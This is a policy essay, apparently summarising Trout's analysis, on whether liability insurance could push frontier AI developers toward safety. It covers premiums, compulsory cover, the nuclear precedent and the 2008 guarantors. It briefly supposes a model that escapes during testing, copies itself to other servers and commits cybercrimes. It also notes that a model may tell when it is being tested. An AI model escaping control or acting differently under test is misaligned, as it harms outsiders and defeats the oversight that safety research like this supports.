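Now suppose the developer must carry insurance, and the insurer charges exactly the expected payout and can tell whether the measure works. If the policy covers the whole harm, adopting the measure cuts the premium from $100 million to $50 million, a saving that easily justifies its cost. If the policy pays at most $1 billion, the measure cuts the premium only from $1 million to $0.5 million, and the developer still does not adopt it.

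| Who bears the loss | Amount at stake | Yearly gain from the measure | Worth $20 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $100 billion | $50 million | Yes |
| Developer without insurance | $10 billion | $5 million | No |
| Developer with $1 billion of cover | $11 billion | $5.5 million | No |
| Developer with $20 billion of cover | $30 billion | $15 million | No |
| Developer whose premium reflects the whole loss | $100 billion | $50 million | Yes |

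The measure would pay for itself only if the developer and its insurer together had at least $40 billion at stake. A $20 billion policy, Trout's upper limit for commercial insurance, would not be enough in this example.

Real premiums could have more effect than these figures suggest, because insurers charge extra for risks they don't understand. After talking to insurers, Trout expects that a few would sell a developer up to a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, for 6% to 10% of the maximum payout each year. At 8%, a $500 million policy would cost $40 million a year. If the insurer halved that price because of the safety measure, the saving alone would pay for the measure. But a developer probably wouldn't buy such an expensive policy unless the law required it.

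Sharing the cost could work better than either. If the measure were research that five such developers could all use, each would pay $4 million and gain $5 million, even without insurance. Each would value the research without being forced to, but would still prefer that the other four paid for it.

### Why developers may take too little care

Trout used to treat judgment-proofness, a company's inability to pay for all the harm it causes, as the main problem in frontier AI, and was surprised to conclude that it is not. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay a $20 billion claim. Several start-ups probably could not have paid that much in 2025, but Anthropic has since gone public and should find it easier to raise money after a large loss. Trout also doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

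In Trout's view, other pressures matter at least as much. Developers are racing for market share, and protection against a rare disaster does not win customers. A developer pays for its own safety research while rivals use the results. A terrible accident at one company would damage the whole industry's reputation, as Three Mile Island damaged nuclear power's, so each company benefits from the others' caution and has less reason to be cautious itself. Founders of young companies also tend to be overconfident, and the company most willing to race ahead may also underestimate the danger most.

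Trout supports the claim of neglect with reports that developers rushed their tests for dangerous abilities, and with a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers wanted society to give safety research more priority. Neither directly measures how much care developers take, but both fit the theory, as do developers' later disclosures.

These pressures are weakest for faults that annoy paying customers, which developers have commercial reasons to fix, and strongest for rare, large accidents that hurt outsiders. Trout's example is a model that escapes during testing, copies itself to other servers and commits major cybercrimes. The break-in at Hugging Face that OpenAI disclosed seven months later was the same type of accident, though it did far less damage. Few victims of such an accident would be customers who could take their business elsewhere.

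### When insurers live up to their potential

A customer's bad incentives only create an opportunity for an insurer to help. Trout identifies several conditions that determine whether the insurer takes it.

- **Customers:** Insurers do more for a few large customers than for many small ones, because inspections and tailored advice cost less relative to the premium.
- **Law:** If a court must decide whether the company was careless, an insurer may find good lawyers cheaper than good safety. After some cyberattacks, lawyers whom insurers supplied have stopped investigators from sharing findings with the victim, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Strict liability, under which a company pays for harm however careful it was, leaves less room for this.
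- **Timing:** Premiums teach a customer little if claims arrive decades after the mistake, as they did with asbestos.
- **Insurer:** Specialists do better than general insurers. So do mutuals, which their customers own, because the owners benefit directly from fewer losses.
- **Competition:** An insurer that pays to make a customer safer may lose that customer to a cheaper rival. A dominant insurer keeps more of the benefit.

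The last condition can backfire. Courts often judge whether a company was careless by comparing it with the rest of its industry, so a dominant insurer can reduce its payouts by keeping the industry's standards low. This does not work under strict liability, where a company is liable even if it was careful.

Insurance also mostly covers accidents. A criminal gang cannot insure itself against damage it does on purpose. If the gang uses a model to attack a bank, the developer's insurer has money at stake only if the law makes the developer pay for failing to prevent the misuse.

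### Trout's verdict on frontier AI

Trout concludes that insurance could substantially reduce the risk of catastrophic AI accidents, but probably won't unless governments intervene. Insurers dislike new risks with few past losses, and developers have little reason to buy very expensive cover. Trout therefore recommends compulsory insurance and compares a bad version of it with a good one.

| | Version Trout rejects | Version Trout recommends |
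|---|---|---|
| Who must buy cover | Many developers and firms that deploy AI | A few developers of the most advanced models |
| Which harms | Many, including small and frequent ones | Named catastrophic risks only |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Allowed | None for the named risks, such as attacks on critical infrastructure |
| Who may insure | Almost any insurer, including one the developer owns | Only insurers with high financial ratings, and none that a single developer owns |

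Large companies often own a pure captive, an insurer that covers only its parent company. Google and Microsoft could use theirs to satisfy a badly written law requiring insurance while keeping all the risk inside the company. A captive would do little to correct its parent's overconfidence, and it would not coordinate research between competitors.

Trout expects ordinary insurers to stop offering catastrophe cover somewhat above $500 million, so the recommended law would need a new kind of insurer. The government would first encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, which could borrow their engineers and spread the cost of research. If they refused, the government could make insurance companies offer cover together through a joint underwriting association. Trout thinks this would cost developers more and do less for safety, but still prefers it to leaving the risk uninsured.

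The invented figures above suggest that the premium on a $2 billion policy would do little by itself to change a developer's behaviour, unless the insurer charged a lot for uncertainty. The policy would have to work mainly through inspections, conditions of cover and shared research. This makes independence essential, because developers would own the mutual and supply its experts, and might agree to go easy on each other. Trout replies that no single developer would control the board, but that wouldn't help if they all wanted the same weak standard. A public regulator that could inspect the mutual and overrule its standards would be a better safeguard.

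CSIS focuses more on what governments should do for insurers. It recommends a national database of AI incidents, modelled on one for aviation, and licensed organisations that check developers' claims independently. It also wants Congress to prepare a public fund for catastrophic losses, to be introduced in stages. Trout and CSIS agree that the private market will not produce good catastrophe cover by itself.

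### Evidence for: nuclear liability

Nuclear power is the closest precedent for Trout's plan. Electricity companies largely refused to build commercial reactors until they could get affordable insurance. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which specified who was liable after an accident, required operators to carry insurance and provided public money for losses above the insured amount. Insurers pooled their money in a joint underwriting association, now called American Nuclear Insurers.

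The scheme needed insurers to put up capital and develop the expertise to use it well. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers to inspect each plant and charges more where they find weaknesses. Its ratings correlate with the public regulator's findings.

The insurers also seem to have judged the danger better than the government did. A government-commissioned study in 1975 estimated one serious reactor accident per 20,000 years of operation. Researchers later calculated from insurers' premiums that the insurers expected about one per 400 years. A 1992 review of actual events showed that the insurers had been closer to the truth, even though they had very few past accidents to learn from.

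Trout (2026) points out in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that serious safety incidents at US nuclear plants have since fallen by more than 90%. Insurers deserve some credit, but a public regulator was also inspecting the plants, and the two effects are hard to separate. Insurers have also never covered the worst case. Adjusted for inflation, their maximum cover is not substantially higher than in 1957, and the public still bears much of the risk above it.

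AI would be harder to insure the way nuclear reactors are. Reactors are few, stay in one place and change slowly, so what an inspector learned last year usually still applies. An AI developer may replace its best model within months, and copies can run all over the world. Nuclear insurers also knew who would be liable. With AI, it is often unclear whether a court would hold the developer, the company using the model or the person who typed the request liable. California dropped the liability clause that might have partly settled this.

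### Evidence against: the financial guarantee insurers of 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, some insurers sold guarantees on complicated investments built out of home loans, promising to pay investors if borrowers stopped paying. The guarantees made the investments look safer, so more people around the world bought them. According to *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website, the insurers could not properly assess what was inside these products. When the loans failed, the insurers suffered heavy losses, and some needed a bailout.

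In this case insurance spread the danger, because investors relied on the guarantor's judgment instead of examining the loans themselves, and the guarantor did not demand enough information from the sellers. AI insurance could do similar damage. Trout expects start-ups to succeed partly because proof of insurance helps cautious companies trust a new AI supplier. If insurers compete for business by asking few questions, a hospital or bank may take a cheap policy as evidence that somebody has tested the model.

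*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* concludes that insurers should cover AI but require good risk management in return, as cyber insurers do. This would help only if insurers checked their customers' practices, because a customer can fill in a questionnaire well without being safe. CSIS notes that the cyber insurance market grew without a reliable way to verify the answers.

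The crisis also poses a problem for Trout's argument that insurers price catastrophes well when they know they are covering them. Trout tests this on cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism, and finds that insurers failed mainly where they had not noticed the risk, as with the attacks of 11 September 2001. Those cases don't include financial guarantees, where the guarantors knew exactly which event they were insuring and still badly underestimated the risk. Trout could reply that they had failed to imagine a nationwide fall in house prices. But then almost any failure could count as a surprise, and the distinction between noticed and unnoticed risks would be little use to a legislator who has to decide in advance whether to trust the price.

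Requiring a high financial rating would not have prevented the failure either, since the leading guarantors had excellent ratings until the crisis. Unlike the guarantors, the nuclear insurers sent engineers to inspect what they insured and did not compete with each other to sell more policies. Anyone designing AI cover should probably copy those two features first.

### Losses without data, losses all at once, and losses too big to pay

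Insurance companies often use nine criteria, known as the Berliner framework, to judge whether a risk is insurable. CSIS cites a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, which found that generative AI failed three of them. Insurers don't know how often losses will occur or how large the worst could be, and they know much less than their customers about how those customers use AI.

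Trout (2026) considers the shortage of past losses a weak objection, because every new risk starts without any. Insurers can have experts attack an AI system to see how it fails, which costs far less than testing a reactor to destruction. They also know what a lawsuit costs. If they cannot judge a developer's safety work, they can still base premiums on its size and how widely customers use its models. That would at least discourage reckless expansion, though it would not reward precautions.

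The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whom Trout is answering, doubt that insurers will price AI cover in a way that makes developers safer. Their doubts seem justified for the most advanced models. Experts can cheaply test a chatbot by attacking it, but the results mean less if the model can tell that it is being tested. The technology may also change before an insurer can learn from its claims. Nuclear insurers have coped without much data, but they had decades to improve their inspections of machines that stayed roughly the same.

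Simultaneous losses are a more serious difficulty, because insurers normally rely on most customers having no claim in a given year. Lyons gives the example of a faulty AI vision system that passes an entire run of defective products, turning one error into thousands of identical claims. A mistake in a leading model could cause similar losses across many industries at once. An insurer might think it had spread its risk by covering hospitals, shops and law firms when all of them depended on a single developer.

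The pandemic showed how insurers can miss connections between risks. Life insurers had planned for a pandemic and managed fairly well, but cyber insurers had not, and their claims rose when employees started working from home on less secure systems. With AI, insurers can reduce this danger by recording which model each customer uses and limiting their total exposure to any one model, but they need customers to disclose which models they use.

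Requiring developers to carry insurance would also help, especially if the law made the developer alone liable for certain catastrophes, as Trout has proposed. The largest claims would then fall on one policy with a known limit, which an insurer can plan for more easily than thousands of policies that all turn out to cover the same event.

Insurers have limited capital to cover losses from advanced AI, however they arrange their policies. US property and casualty insurers have about $1.1 trillion to absorb unexpected losses, but that money backs all their policies, including those for fires, storms and car accidents. Insurers paid $32.5 billion after the 2001 terrorist attacks, then stopped offering terrorism cover or raised its price steeply. At Chicago's O'Hare airport, the price per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. Building projects stalled because lenders required insurance that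 developers could no longer get, and the government had to support the market.

A similar retreat after an AI disaster could leave hospitals and banks uninsured just when they needed to replace a faulty system. Congress could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance that the government will pay losses above a certain amount, as it does for nuclear accidents. If developers get this protection for free, they have less reason to be careful. Trout therefore suggests charging them a premium that rises with the risk, though nobody knows how to set one accurately. No fund could compensate anyone for an extinction-level disaster, so insurance could help there only if precautions against smaller catastrophes also reduced the chance of the largest.

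The good record of cyber insurance does little to ease the worry about capital. The NotPetya attack cost about $10 billion worldwide in 2017, yet US cyber insurers paid out only about a third of their premiums in claims that year. Trout takes this as a sign of sensible pricing but admits that strict limits and exclusions also explain it. Insurers covered about $3 billion of NotPetya's cost, and the victims bore most of the rest.

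### What a law written without insurers would miss

Legislators might make mistakes about the wording of insurance policies, which few people outside the industry read. If a law required each AI developer to carry $2 billion of liability cover, a developer could satisfy it by buying a policy that excludes cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Banks would be among the likely victims of such an attack, and they would discover the gap in cover only afterwards. A state insurance commissioner could help create that gap by approving the exclusion without consulting the officials responsible for AI. New York's Department of Financial Services could avoid this more easily because it will oversee both insurers and AI developers.

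The $2 billion might provide less coverage than it seemed to. Many policies have one limit for the year and a much lower one for all claims from a single error. Trout gives the example of a company with a limit of $5 million per error. If one data breach leads to 50 lawsuits, its insurer pays $5 million in total. A law that specified only the yearly limit could leave the victims of one catastrophic error with a fraction of the promised sum. A policy might also cover only claims made while it is in force, so harm discovered two years later would be covered only by a policy from that later year.

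An insurer could tell legislators whether anyone would sell the cover a law requires, and at what price. If legislators required every developer to carry $10 billion of cover next year, the market would probably offer nothing suitable. Small developers would then have to stop work, while the largest could pay to set up a captive (an insurer they own), if the law allowed that. Legislators might want to halt development that nobody will insure, but they should understand that effect before they pass the requirement.

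Besides warning about wording, insurers can contribute claims data, which would complement what banks know. They also have methods for estimating losses from events that have rarely or never happened, which they developed for hurricanes and terrorism. And they know which safety promises an outsider can verify. For example, an inspector can check compliance more easily when a rule requires a particular control than when it only requires a company to "maintain strong security."

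Insurers need more from governments than the yearly totals of AI incidents that California will publish. Officials could give licensed insurers confidential access to the incident reports, with names removed where necessary. An insurer could then see, for example, that a fault kept recurring after a certain kind of update, and charge less to customers who tested for it.

Insurers should not write the law alone, because they would gain from compulsory cover, public money for the worst losses, and a low limit on what they must pay. They may also prefer narrow definitions of harm. Trout expects the insurance lobby to be less of a problem than critics fear, citing a study that found little sign that it influenced changes to US liability law in the 1970s and 1980s. This is only modestly reassuring, given how readily state commissioners approved the AI exclusions.

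Officials can limit this bias and still get much of the benefit by asking several insurers to quote for a draft requirement before it becomes law. Each insurer would have to state its price, limit per event, exclusions and the safety measures it would demand. If every insurer excluded the same harm, legislators would know which part of the risk needed a direct safety rule or public money. Officials could publish the quotations without customers' details so that developers, victims' lawyers and independent evaluators could challenge the insurers' assumptions.
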